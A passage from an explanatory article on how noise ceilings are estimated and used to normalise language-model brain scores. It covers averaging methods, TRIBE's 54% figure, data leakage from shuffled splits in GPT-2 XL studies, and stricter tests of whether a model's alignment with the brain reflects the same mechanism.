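Dividing by the ceiling matters most when comparing brain regions. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* compares 15 models with recordings of 17 people who saw the same concepts as sentences, pictures and clouds of related words. The models better predicted areas that responded more consistently to a concept across the three forms. Across 360 areas, the correlation between this consistency and the brain score was 0.79 for sentences. Noise alone could produce this pattern, because a noisy area has both inconsistent responses and low brain scores. The researchers therefore adjusted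 for a noise ceiling estimated between participants, and the overall trend remained.

A normalised score also depends on how researchers divide by the ceiling. In an invented example, a model scores 0.6 in voxel A, which has a ceiling of 0.8, and 0.05 in voxel B, which is much noisier and has a ceiling of 0.2.

### Correlations or shares of variance

Dividing each voxel's correlation by its ceiling gives 75% for voxel A and 25% for voxel B. Squaring the scores and ceilings before dividing gives the share of explainable variance, which is 56% for A and 6% for B. Squaring a fraction below 1 lowers it, so a paper that divides correlations will report a higher percentage when the score is below the ceiling.

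Squaring also removes the sign of a negative correlation. In a voxel with no signal, a model's correlation falls below zero by chance about half the time, and squaring makes those negative values look like successful predictions. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, avoid this by multiplying each correlation by its absolute value, which keeps the sign. Two voxels with no signal and correlations of 0.06 and −0.06 then correctly average to zero.

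### Averaging over voxels

Most studies report one number for a region or for the whole brain. Maier and colleagues describe the usual procedure of dividing each voxel's score by its own ceiling and then averaging the ratios. Another way is to divide the average score by the average ceiling. Some researchers raise very low ceilings to a fixed minimum or drop the voxels that have them. The table applies these choices to voxels A and B.

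| Method | Correlations | Squared correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two ratios | 50% | 31% |
| Divide the average score by the average ceiling | 65% | 53% |
| Average the ratios, with no ceiling allowed below 0.25 | 48% | 30% |
| Average the ratios, using only voxels with a ceiling above 0.4 | 75% | 56% |

The same model and the same recordings give anything from 30% to 75%.

Averaging the ratios counts every voxel equally, however little signal it has. Dividing the averages weights each voxel's ratio by its ceiling, so voxel A counts four times as much as voxel B, or sixteen times as much with squared correlations. The 53% in the table is the easiest of the eight figures to interpret. If both voxels' responses have the same total variance, it is the share of their combined explainable variance that the model explains.

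The two calculations can differ much less on real data. For wav2vec 2.0, the speech model that Millet and colleagues tested, the average ratio is 19% and the ratio of the averages is 21%. But even a small difference can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a rival model scores 0.56 in voxel A and 0.08 in voxel B. Its average correlation is 0.32, slightly below the original model's 0.325, but its average ratio is 55%, above the original model's 50%.

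Errors in the estimated ceilings also bias the average of the ratios upward. Take a voxel with a true ceiling of 0.10 and a model that scores 0.08, or 80% of it. Suppose the estimated ceiling is 0.05 half the time and 0.15 the other half. The estimates are right on average, but the ratios are 160% and 53%, which average to 107%. A ceiling that is too low raises the ratio by more than one that is too high by the same amount lowers it. Over many such voxels, dividing the average score by the average ceiling would still give 80%.

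### Voxels with low ceilings

Because small errors matter so much when the ceiling is low, researchers often leave out noisy voxels, though their cut-offs vary widely. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, keep voxels in language regions with an estimated ceiling above 0.05. They fine-tuned language models to predict brain activity badly, to test whether the models' language skills would suffer, and used the cut-off both in training and in measuring the drop in brain scores. Antonello and colleagues show only voxels above 0.35 in their brain maps, and Kolling and Toneva analyse only those above 0.4.

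A cut-off on the ceiling means little without the number of recordings averaged. The example voxel has a ceiling of 0.32 for one hearing of a story and 0.43 for the average of two, so a cut-off of 0.4 would exclude it from a study that used one hearing and include it in a study that averaged two. With one hearing, a voxel passes that cut-off only if its noise variance per hearing is less than about 5 times its signal variance. With ten averaged hearings, the limit rises to about 52 times.

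A strict cut-off sets an upper limit on the share of explainable variance that a model explained. Kolling and Toneva kept only voxels with an estimated ceiling above 0.4, which means an explainable variance above 16%. The squared correlation of LLaMA2-7B in these voxels was 0.039 on average. If the ceilings are right and apply to the responses that the model had to predict, LLaMA2-7B explained less than about 24% of the explainable variance.

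Kolling and Toneva compared LLaMA2-7B with SCRIBE, a set of 65 ratings of each word's meaning in context, covering properties such as motion, speech and time. SCRIBE could also account for 71% of the variance that LLaMA2-7B explained. LLaMA2-7B explained 0.039, so the part SCRIBE could also account for is 0.028, which is less than 18% of what a perfect model would explain.

Choosing voxels by their estimated ceilings also makes the estimates for the chosen voxels too high on average, which makes their normalised scores too low. Some voxels pass only because their estimate came out too high by chance, while others drop out because theirs came out too low. Researchers can avoid this bias by using some repetitions to choose voxels and the others to estimate their ceilings.

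Antonello and colleagues use a minimum instead of a cut-off. They raise every ceiling below 0.25 to 0.25, so no normalised score can be more than four times the raw score. This lowers the ratio in voxel B from 25% to 20%. The minimum prevents absurdly high values, but it also makes a high score impossible in a very noisy voxel. A perfect model would get only 40% in a voxel with a true ceiling of 0.10.

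Antonello and colleagues also map the ceiling minus the score, which they call the room for improvement. Subtracting avoids dividing by tiny numbers, but it can make a poor model look good where the ceiling is low. The room for improvement is 0.20 in voxel A and 0.15 in voxel B, so the model seems closer to optimal in B, even though it reached only a quarter of the ceiling there. To limit this problem, they draw voxels with low ceilings more transparently. On their map, the angular gyrus, a region involved in processing the meaning of language, still had much room for improvement. Parts of the precuneus, on the inner surface of the brain, and of the higher auditory cortex had almost none.

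### What TRIBE's 54% measures

The Algonauts 2025 contest asked teams to predict the brain responses of four people watching films. The organisers divided the cortex into 1,000 parcels and averaged the voxels in each. They ranked 263 teams by the correlation between predicted and measured responses, averaged over all parcels and people, for six films unlike those in the training data. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) won with a mean correlation of 0.2146. It feeds the activations of a language model, an audio model and a video model to a transformer, which replaces the usual ridge regression and learns to predict the responses of all four people together.

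All five leading teams did worst on the same person, for whom TRIBE scored 0.17, compared with 0.24 for the person it predicted best. TRIBE also scored 0.32 on an unseen season of the comedy *Friends* but only 0.17 on a silent Charlie Chaplin film. The lower raw scores could be due to noisier recordings or worse predictions by the model, and telling which would require a ceiling for each person and film.

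d'Ascoli and colleagues estimated a ceiling from two films, *Hidden Figures* and the nature documentary *Life*, which each participant had watched twice. They correlated the responses to the two viewings in each parcel. With ρ for that correlation, their ceiling is

√(2ρ / (1 + ρ))

This is the split-half formula with one viewing in each half. They divided the model's correlation in each parcel by this ceiling and got an average of 0.54, which they describe as 54% of the explainable variance.

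TRIBE's 0.54 is a ratio of correlations, so the share of variance explained is its square, about 0.29. The paper gives the spread across parcels as ±0.1. If that is a standard deviation, squaring the ratio in each parcel before averaging gives 0.30. By its own ceiling, TRIBE therefore explains about 30% of the explainable variance. That is a good result for a model that has to predict the whole cortex, but it leaves most of that variance unexplained.

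The ceiling may also apply to different data than the score does. The formula gives the ceiling for the average of two viewings, but d'Ascoli and colleagues don't say which recordings they scored, or whether they averaged the viewings first. If they scored single viewings, the correct ceiling is √ρ, which is lower, so the model did better than 0.54. The next table shows by how much, for three values of ρ.

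| Correlation between viewings | Ceiling, average of two | Ceiling, one viewing | Corrected normalised score | Share of explainable variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 39% |

The middle row is probably the closest. TRIBE's average correlation on held-out recordings was about 0.31, and dividing that by 0.54 gives a typical ceiling of 0.57. If that row is right, the model explains about half of the explainable variance, and the published 54% is nearly right only because two mistakes cancel.

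The same uncertainty affects the parcels where TRIBE came closest to the ceiling, in auditory and language cortex. For a parcel with ρ of 0.5, a perfect model tested on single viewings could reach only 87% of the published ceiling. If d'Ascoli and colleagues scored single viewings, TRIBE may already explain all that a model can in some of these parcels.

The films may not match either, which matters because a ceiling depends on how much signal the test stimulus evokes. *Predicting Brain Responses to Natural Movies with Multimodal LLMs* (Torrico Villanueva, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that came fourth in the contest, with a score of 0.2085. On films left out of its training data, the team's basic model scored 0.304 for a season of *Friends*, 0.252 for *Hidden Figures* and 0.192 for *Life*. Part of the drop must come from the training data, which consisted mostly of other *Friends*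 episodes. But if *Life* also evokes a weaker signal, a ceiling estimated from it would be too low for *Friends*, and a normalised score for *Friends* would be too high.

Researchers could settle all of this by estimating the ceiling and the score on the same recordings, averaged the same way. For the two films that people watched twice, this would require no new scans.

TRIBE's scores are also hard to compare with scores for individual voxels. Averaging the voxels in a parcel removes some noise, as d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge, so it probably raises both the score and the ceiling. A correlation of 0.31 for parcels could correspond to a much lower one for voxels.

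### Scores above the ceiling

No model can beat the true ceiling on average, so a normalised score above 100% means that either the score or the estimated ceiling is inaccurate. Chance is one reason this happens. Antonello and colleagues saw ratios above 1 in some noisy voxels, attributed them to random noise, and introduced the minimum of 0.25 for that reason.

Even with the exact ceiling, a perfect model would score above it in about half of all voxels. How far above depends on the voxel's ceiling. In a test of 300 independent images, about ten minutes of a story, a perfect model's measured correlation would typically be off by about 0.05 in the example voxel, whose single-subject ceiling is 0.32. It would score more than 116% of the ceiling in roughly one such voxel in six. Where the ceiling is 0.95, the typical error is only about 0.006, so a score of 105% would be very unlikely. Real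 chance errors are larger because neighbouring images are not independent.

Scores that exceed the ceiling by chance should therefore appear mainly in noisy voxels and should not recur in the same voxels with a different test story. They should also mostly disappear when researchers divide a region's average score by its average ceiling. But nearby voxels share some of their noise, so a small region's average score can still exceed its average ceiling by chance.

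A ceiling estimate that is too low has a more lasting effect. Several methods underestimate the ceiling, including comparing two half-groups without correction and averaging data from people whose brains respond differently. Maier and colleagues note that papers frequently report model scores above ceilings from leave-one-out prediction. They suggest that the extrapolation may be responsible, because its exponential curve levels off too early and ignores overfitting.

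In the example voxel, the curve levelled off at 0.22 instead of 0.32. A model that scores 0.25 reaches 79% of the true ceiling but appears to reach 114%. This excess would recur on new test data, and any other model that scored above 0.22 would show it too.

If a model reliably reaches 0.25 on data that its encoding model has never seen, the true ceiling must be at least 0.25, and the estimate of 0.22 is too low. Researchers can therefore use good models, alongside the other subjects, to estimate the ceiling. As with any choice of the highest estimate, they should pick the model on one set of data and measure its score on another.

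Scores can also exceed the ceiling when the two are calculated for different targets. In the example voxel, a perfect model tested on the average of two hearings scores 0.43, which is 135% of the ceiling for one hearing. TRIBE may have the opposite problem. It may divide a score for one viewing by a ceiling for two, which would make a model look worse than it is.

Cleaning the recordings differently for the ceiling and the model test can create the same mismatch. Antonello and colleagues found that the signal in some voxels drifts over about the first minute of a scan. Early in a story, a language model has little context, and its activations reflect how recently the story started. The encoding model learns to predict the drift from these activations, which raised scores by up to 20%, mostly in early auditory cortex. They therefore excluded the first 100 seconds of each test story. If they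 had estimated the ceilings from trimmed recordings but tested the model on untrimmed ones, scores in some voxels could have exceeded their ceilings even though the model's activations captured nothing more about language.

### Predicting the group better than a person does

Readers can easily mistake another quantity for a ceiling, as the example of TRIBE v2, a successor to TRIBE, shows. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained the model on recordings of 25 people and tested it on 695 others in four datasets. During training, the model sometimes had to predict responses without information about whose brain they came from, so it can predict a typical viewer's or listener's response without any recordings of the new people.

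d'Ascoli and colleagues correlated these predictions with the average response of each group. For comparison, they computed each person's leave-one-out correlation with the rest of the group. In all four datasets, the model predicted the group average better than most individuals did. The gap was largest for the Human Connectome Project, in which 176 people watched films in a powerful 7-tesla scanner. There the model reached a correlation of about 0.4, twice that of the median person.

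A model can predict the group average better than one person does and still fall well below the noise ceiling. In the example voxel, one person's response correlates with the average of 175 others at only 0.31, because noise makes up 90% of the variance in that person's recording. The average of all 176 people contains very little noise, so the group-average ceiling is 0.98. A model that scores 0.62 against that average would double the individual's score but reach only 64% of the ceiling, and it would explain 40% of the explainable variance.

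A similar calculation gives a rough ceiling for the real data if we treat the cortex as a single voxel in which everyone shares the same signal. If the median person correlates with the group at 0.2, the noise variance in one recording is about 21 times the signal variance. With 176 people, the group-average ceiling is then about 0.94. The model's correlation of 0.4 would be 42% of that ceiling, and the model would explain about 18% of the explainable variance. If people's signals differ, some of the disagreement between them isn't noise, and the ceiling is higher.

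Under the same assumptions, the comparison with individuals implies that TRIBE v2 predicts the group's response about as well as the average of four or five viewers would. Such predictions could help someone plan an experiment before scanning anyone, as d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest. The paper does not estimate a noise ceiling for the test data.

They also observe that the model predicts group averages better than individual responses. Any model would, because one person's recording is much noisier than the group average. In the example voxel, predictions that correlate at 0.62 with the group average would correlate at only 0.20 with one person's recording, but both scores are 64% of their respective ceilings.

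Scores from the two versions of TRIBE are not directly comparable either. For the second, d'Ascoli and colleagues removed slow drifts from the recordings, which lowered the scores significantly. They had found that a model given a long stretch of the stimulus could predict these drifts and score higher than it should in regions that are otherwise hard to predict.

### Reporting an interval

Most ceilings that researchers estimate by comparing people are lower bounds, so the true ceiling lies between the estimate and 1. In such cases, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval that contains the true normalised score. The lower end is the raw brain score, which would be the normalised score if the true ceiling were 1. The upper end is the raw score divided by the estimated ceiling, capped at 1.

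For a group average, the interval can be narrow. With the average of eighteen people as the target, the example voxel has a ceiling of 0.82, so a model that scores 0.60 would have an interval from 0.60 to 0.73. Squaring both ends gives 36% to 54% of the variance.

For individual people, the interval is usually wide. In the voxel where half the people mixed two latent signals differently from the other half, the best estimate of the ceiling from eighteen people was 0.22, and the true ceiling was 0.32. If a model scored 0.19, the interval for its score divided by the ceiling would run from 0.19 to 0.86, and the true value would be 0.60. The lower end is far too pessimistic because it assumes that a single fMRI recording has no noise, which nobody believes. Recording the same people repeatedly would show how much noise there is and so raise the lower end.

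The interval also assumes that the estimate is a lower bound. In weak voxels with short recordings, the split-half and across-trial variance methods tend to give ceilings that are too high, which makes the upper end of the interval too low. Capping the upper end at 1 also hides the cases in which a model's score exceeded the estimate. Researchers who cap it could report how many voxels exceeded their ceilings, which would help readers judge whether the estimate was too low.

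Following this advice makes some published claims much weaker. Caucheteux and colleagues' score of 0.23, which they reported as 60% of the maximum, becomes an interval from 0.23 to 0.60. Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT-2 XL reached nearly 100% of a ceiling of 0.32, so its raw score was about 0.32 and its interval runs from there to about 1.

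## What a score at the ceiling shows about a model

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the strongest language models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variance in people's responses to sentences. Earlier models had predicted 30 to 50% at most. Later studies treated such models as candidate explanations of how people process language. A score at the ceiling supports that conclusion only with several further assumptions, all of which critics have questioned.

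### The claim and its premises

The top model was GPT-2 XL, which processes text from left to right and was trained to predict the next word. The table gives its scores on the three datasets and the raw correlations they imply.

| Dataset | Recordings | Ceiling | GPT-2 XL, share of ceiling | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | fMRI, 10 readers | 0.32 | nearly 100% | about 0.32 |
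| Sentences | Electrodes on the brain, 5 readers | 0.17 | nearly 100% | about 0.17 |
| Stories | fMRI, 5 listeners | 0.20 | 32% | about 0.06 |

The claim therefore holds for two of the three datasets. The shares are ratios of correlations, so 32% for the stories means about 10% of the explainable variance. Schrimpf and colleagues gave most weight to the passages, which had the most reliable recordings. They suggested that GPT-2 XL fell short on the stories because language models focus on local coherence, while a story may require longer context.

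They also found that models with better next-word prediction tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44), whereas scores on other language tests, such as judging grammaticality, showed no such relationship. They took this as evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. An untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights still reached about 51% of the ceiling on average, which suggested to them that the architecture contributes to the match. They concluded that such networks are "viable hypotheses" about the brain.

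To conclude that a model at the ceiling processes language as the brain does, one has to accept four premises:

1. The ceiling is right, so the model has captured nearly all of the signal.
2. The score comes from the model's representation of language.
3. The signal that people share consists of language processing.
4. Systems that predict the same responses work in the same way.

### If the ceiling is too low

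Schrimpf and colleagues obtained their ceiling of 0.32 by extrapolating from predictions between a few people, a method that tends to underestimate the ceiling. If the true ceiling were 0.45, a score of 0.32 would be 71% of it and would explain about half of the explainable variance.

The ceiling could also be too high. Schrimpf and colleagues computed it with the same regression procedure as the scores, and a flaw in that procedure let noise leak from the training data into the test data. Predictions from other people's recordings could have benefited from the leak, as predictions from a language model's activations did. The published figures don't show which error is larger.

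More recently, *From Language to Cognition* (2025) tested models on the largest set of rigorous neural language benchmarks at the time and found that the benchmarks remain unsaturated, so language models still have variance left to explain. It also found that the link between next-word prediction and brain scores fades once models surpass human language proficiency.

### Leakage from shuffled data

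Schrimpf and colleagues fitted each encoding model to a random 80% of the stimuli and tested it on the other 20%. Some sentences of a passage were therefore in the training data while their neighbours were in the test data. Because neighbouring measurements share noise, a regression trained on the neighbours of a test sentence can predict part of the noise in that sentence's measurement.

The proof that no model can beat the ceiling assumes that the predictions are unrelated to the noise, and shuffling breaks that assumption. The ceiling for one person's recording of the example voxel is 0.32. Suppose that the noise correlates at 0.3 between neighbouring images and at 0.09 between images two steps apart, while the signal is unrelated from image to image. Averaging the two neighbours of a test image then gives a prediction that correlates with the test image at 0.37, which is above the ceiling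 even though the prediction uses no information about the story.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a baseline on this principle in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, using the same three datasets. They gave each sentence a list of numbers similar to those of neighbouring sentences in the same passage and unrelated to those of other passages. The numbers contain no information about the words. With shuffled data, this timing-only model outscored GPT-2 XL on the passages. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance GPT-2 XL explained in one of the two reading experiments and 62.7% in the other. On the stories, its R² was about 100 times that of GPT-2 XL.

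Holding out whole passages or stories fixes this. The timing-only model then scores zero by design, because nothing it learned about one passage applies to another. GPT-2 XL still predicted responses to the passages, but its middle layers now scored highest, whereas its early and late layers had scored highest with shuffled data. Across layers, scores from the two tests correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other, so shuffling had not simply raised every score by a similar amount.

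With whole passages held out, GPT-2 XL explained on average 3.4% of the variance in the language areas. If the ceiling is 0.32, about 10% of the variance is explainable, and the model explained about a third of that, not nearly all of it as originally claimed. This comparison is rough, because the two studies average over voxels differently and the ceiling may be wrong, but it makes the original claim hard to defend for this dataset.

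Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues extended the analysis to 44 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026; earlier version released in 2025 as *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*). With whole passages, sentences or stories held out for testing, next-word prediction no longer correlated significantly with brain scores among models that take context into account. The correlation appeared only when the comparison included simple word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers and do badly on both measures.

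The advantage of left-to-right models such as GPT-2 over models that read in both directions also largely disappeared. It depended partly on how researchers summarise a model's activations for a sentence. Left-to-right models scored significantly higher on the passages in 51% of the comparisons when Hadidi and colleagues used only the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word), but in fewer than 10% when they averaged or summed the activations over the whole sentence.

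The critics and defenders agree about shuffling and disagree mostly about how far the problem extends. In *Open reviews* (2025), Nastase accepted that the leak undermines the core results of the 2021 study but objected to generalising from three small and unusual datasets. He pointed to a study by Caucheteux and King that found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in 100 people scanned with fMRI and 95 recorded with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the three datasets and describe the evidence elsewhere as mixed but leaning positive.

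### Sentence length and word position

A model can also score well on properly separated data for reasons that have little to do with understanding language. The clearest case is the untrained GPT-2 XL. Feghhi and colleagues found that two features, a sentence's length and its position in the passage, accounted for 98.4% of the variance the untrained network explained in one reading experiment and 100% in the other. The network's high scores had earlier seemed to show that its architecture is brain-like.

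A network with random weights carries both features. One of its early steps turns numbers that average zero into numbers with a positive average, so the sum of the activations over a sentence grows with the number of words. The network also adds a fixed code for each position in the text, which gives sentences at the same place in different passages similar activations.

For the trained network, Feghhi and colleagues added features step by step and measured R² on held-out passages.

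| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| The same, plus fixed word meanings | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| GPT-2 XL alone | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| All features, including GPT-2 XL | 0.032 | 0.045 |

In the second experiment, the simple features beat GPT-2 XL. The last row includes two features that the other rows omit, each word's sense in context and the sentence's grammatical structure. GPT-2 XL did better than the simple features in the first experiment, so those features do not explain everything.

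Hadidi and colleagues calculated how much of the variance explained by GPT-2 XL a simpler model could also explain. When they held out whole passages, the simpler model combined position, word rate and fixed word meanings. For the electrode recordings and the stories, position and word rate were enough.

| Dataset | Timing-only model, shuffled data | Simple features, separated data |
|---|---|---|
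| Passages | over 80% | over 85% |
| Sentences (electrodes) | over 50% | over 80% |
| Stories | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

These percentages show overlap but don't establish a cause. In the electrode recordings, activity at many sites rises from word to word as readers build up the meaning of a sentence. A feature that counts words will predict this rise, and so will a model that represents the growing meaning. Hadidi and colleagues accept that researchers can't tell the two apart using such data. They conclude that the passages are poorly suited to showing which linguistic features drive a model's score, but they don't claim that the model captures nothing linguistic.

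The choice of voxels may matter too, because the studies kept only areas that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of nonwords. Nastase notes that these areas might be uniformly active during reading, whereas an encoding model needs responses that vary with the content. Feghhi and colleagues also acknowledge that complex features could have a larger advantage in datasets with many hours of recordings per person.

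### Signals that people share for other reasons

A ceiling based on other people's recordings includes every response that the stimulus evokes in all of them, such as a faster heartbeat. Maier and colleagues also point to changes in gaze. A film scene can draw every viewer's eyes to the same corner of the screen, and the visual cortex then responds to the new view. People listening to a story all hear the same pauses and rapid passages.

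Suppose the loudness and pace of speech contribute a variance of 0.9 to the signal in the example voxel, the meaning of the story contributes 0.1, and the two are unrelated. A model that represents only loudness and pace would reach √0.9, or 95%, of the ceiling. A model that represents only meaning would reach √0.1, or 32%. A ranking by brain score would put the first model far ahead, even if the researcher were interested in meaning.

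A model that reached exactly 100% of the ceiling would have to capture the meaning too, because the ceiling includes all the signal. The objection is therefore strongest for scores slightly below the ceiling, where the missing few percent could be the part of interest. Because estimated ceilings are uncertain, a score that looks like 100% may actually be slightly below it.

Researchers can put the unwanted features into the same regression as the language model and measure how much the language model adds. In the example, one person's recording has 10% explainable variance, and sound accounts for 9 percentage points of it. A language model that adds half a percentage point explains half of what remains, although the combined score rises only from 0.30 to 0.31. According to Nastase, many fMRI studies have included word rate and similar features since 2016. Researchers often give each group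 of features its own ridge penalty, because a single penalty can make the regression underuse a small group when it is fitted alongside thousands of activations.

Removing all the variance that word rate predicts may also remove some variance due to language processing, because speakers slow down at important moments and long sentences tend to carry more information. The variance a model explains beyond the simple features is therefore a cautious estimate of its contribution, and the variance it explains when fitted by itself is a generous one.

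### Different mechanisms with the same score

Even a perfect score on clean data would leave open how the brain produces the signal. An encoding model uses activations only through weighted sums. Write x for the activations of one model and M for any invertible matrix, and suppose a second model has the activations xM. Then

x·w = (xM)·(M⁻¹w)

so the second model makes exactly the same predictions with the weights M⁻¹w. Apart from small effects of the ridge penalty, the two get the same score, although their individual units may respond to quite different things.

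A model can also reach the ceiling when most of its units are unrelated to the brain's signal. If 10 of a model's 100 units carry the entire signal and the other 90 do something unrelated, then with enough data the regression gives those 90 weights near zero and the model reaches the ceiling. The regression can also add computations that the model never performs, such as subtracting one feature from another when a voxel responds to their difference.

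Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether brain scores can identify the right mechanism when the answer is known. They replaced the brain with an artificial vision network and tried to work out its design from its responses. The six candidate networks included convolutional designs, which apply the same small filters across an image; a recurrent design with feedback connections; and a transformer, which relies on attention. One candidate had the same design as the target but usually different starting weights. The responses had no noise, so conditions were better than in any brain recording.

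Under ridge regression, the right design had the highest median score for most layers of the target networks, but not for several others. When the target was ResNet18, which has no feedback connections, the recurrent network CORnet-S sometimes scored highest. A neuroscientist with those results would wrongly conclude that the target has feedback.

Han and colleagues then tested whether scores can at least be used to distinguish convolution from attention. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets. The two groups' scores overlapped across most layers, and in some layers they did not differ significantly. On actual recordings from the monkey visual cortex, networks with very different designs also got almost the same scores, with a standard deviation across networks below 0.03 outside the primary visual cortex.

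They did find that centered kernel alignment, a relative of representational similarity analysis that fits no regression, gave the right design the highest score for every target they tested, although some wrong designs came close. Identification also improved when the images were more natural than the textures and noise that researchers often use for early visual areas. Measuring every unit of the target instead of a sample of 3,000 further widened the gap between the right and wrong designs.

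Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a similar test on behaviour. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. They then generated artificial judgements from each fitted model and checked whether comparing the models on those judgements would identify the one that had generated them. They warn in the subtitle that the best-fitting model isn't always the right one.

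A score at the ceiling is not enough to show that a model's design is right, and a model with the right design can also fall short of the ceiling. Han and colleagues found that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicts the monkey brain about as well as it predicts another AlexNet trained from a different random start. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *How to estimate noise ceilings for computational models of visual cortex*, point out that ceilings usually ignore this variation between copies of the same model. They propose a combined ceiling that accounts for the reliability of trials, subjects and models, and report that the models' unreliability strongly limits how much variance they can explain.

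The same difficulty affects claims about what a language model's score means. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* found that language models predict brain activity in Mandarin, English and French listeners. If prediction or compression explained the match, one would expect how surprising each word was, or how far each layer compresses its information, to reproduce the pattern of scores across layers, but neither did. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offer another explanation. Models that learn to predict words may discover useful features of language, and these features would predict brain responses whether or not the brain works by predicting words.

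### Comparing a model with other brains

One response to these problems is to test whether a model could pass for another brain. In Alan Turing's test, a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather et al., 2025) proposes a version that also compares internal representations. A model passes if its behaviour and internal representations differ from a brain's by no more than one brain's differ from another's.

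This test demands more than a ceiling does. A model has to match behaviour as well as recordings, so a network with brain-like activations fails if it makes mistakes no person would make. Schrimpf and colleagues had already tested models on one kind of behaviour, the time people spend reading each word, and GPT-2 XL came close to the ceiling there too. The test also uses the difference between brains as its standard, so researchers have to measure that difference with the same method they apply to the model.

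Noise makes this standard easy to misuse. In the example voxel, two people's responses correlate at only 0.10. A model that correlates at 0.10 with each person would match that, but it would reach only 32% of the single-subject ceiling and explain a tenth of the explainable variance. The model has an advantage over a second person because its predictions contain no measurement noise. A fair test would estimate how well people's signals agree without noise. In this voxel they agree perfectly, so the model would have to reach the ceiling.

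The ceiling is lower where people's brains respond differently, even without noise. In the voxel where half of the eighteen people combine two latent signals as a sum and the other half as a difference, two people of the same kind correlate at 1 and two of different kinds at 0, which averages to 0.47. A model that has only the first latent signal correlates at 0.71 with everyone. By this one measure it would count as a typical brain, even though it misses half the signal in every person.

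A single score per region therefore isn't enough. *Only Brains Align with Brains* adds a comparison across regions of the visual cortex. Each region resembles some regions more than others, and this pattern is very stable from person to person. A model that matches one region should show the same pattern of resemblance to the rest. Even top-ranked models often failed to show it, and models with nearly equal scores for a region differed sharply in this comparison. The paper distinguishes models that serve as tools, for which ordinary scores may be enough, from models meant to explain how the visual cortex computes.

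### Mapping in both directions

The flexible regression is the other weak point. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the map from the inter-animal transform class, the strictest set of functions that still maps one subject's responses accurately onto another's. A map that is too strict, such as one that pairs single voxels by position, fails to match even two human brains, while one that is too flexible can match almost anything to a brain. A model should need no more flexibility to match a brain than another real brain does.

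They then use these maps in both directions, predicting the brain from the model and the model from the brain. In the earlier example, 90 of the model's 100 units do something unrelated to the brain. This model gets a perfect score when it predicts the brain, but the brain predicts only 10 of its 100 units. If a model instead lacks part of the brain's signal, the brain may predict all of the model's units, but the model can't predict all of the brain. To resemble a typical subject, a model must do well in both directions.

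Predicting model units from brain recordings needs its own ceiling, because the noisy recording is now the predictor. If a model unit carried exactly the signal of the example voxel, one person's recording would predict it with a score of 0.32, and the average of eighteen people's recordings would reach 0.82. Using several voxels with the same signal could raise these scores. A low score in this direction could also mean that the recording is too coarse, since one fMRI voxel mixes the activity of a great many neurons. A model with the right units could then appear to have too many.

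The method requires enough shared stimuli to learn maps between subjects and between each subject and the model. Its results so far concern vision and favour topographical networks, whose units have positions on a simulated sheet and tend to respond like their neighbours. Thobani and colleagues also argue that the method shows no inherent conflict between predicting the brain well and finding an accurate mechanism, so a stricter test need not reward models that predict worse.

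### Comparisons that hold up

Noise ceilings are still useful despite these objections. Schrimpf and colleagues' raw correlations of about 0.32 and 0.17 don't show whether GPT-2 XL predicts the passage data better than the electrode recordings, because the two datasets differ in noise. Dividing each correlation by a sound ceiling answers that question, whatever one believes about mechanisms. A ceiling also helps explain a low score. On the stories, Feghhi and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL did no better than predicting the average response in any brain region after correcting for the number of tests, while Hadidi and colleagues found a score slightly above zero. A ceiling estimated from properly separated data would show whether those recordings contained any predictable signal.

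The leakage problem is also limited. Nastase checked papers from several leading groups and found that they held out continuous stretches of the recording or entire stories. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of other datasets and found only one that shuffled. They say their work is not a blanket criticism of the field.

Comparisons between closely matched models avoid many of the remaining difficulties. If two models predict the same voxels in the same recordings, an error in the ceiling can't change which one scores higher in any voxel. Features that both models include, such as the number of words per image, can't explain the difference between them.

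Merlin and Toneva used this approach in their 2022 study of people reading a Harry Potter chapter. They wanted to know whether GPT-2 models match the brain only because of the words themselves and the ability to predict the next one. They made two changes to the models:

1. They scrambled the order of the words in each stretch of twenty. The words stay the same, so a fall in the brain score must come from something beyond individual words.
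2. They trained a copy of each model further on other parts of the chapter, which improved both its next-word prediction and its brain score. They stopped at the point where scrambling hurt its next-word prediction about as much as it hurt the original model's.

Merlin and Toneva then measured how much scrambling lowered each version's brain score. The further-trained model lost more in the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, two regions involved in language. Scrambling hurt next-word prediction equally in both versions, so neither next-word prediction nor word meanings could account for the extra loss. They suggest that the extra match comes from information that spans several words.

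The argument relies on brain scores rising linearly with next-word prediction. Merlin and Toneva checked this in their own data and found a correlation of 0.61, which only partly supports the assumption. The effect was also smaller in larger models, which they attribute to having too little text for the further training. Still, leaks, word rate and errors in the ceiling are unlikely to explain the effect, because each affects both models almost equally.

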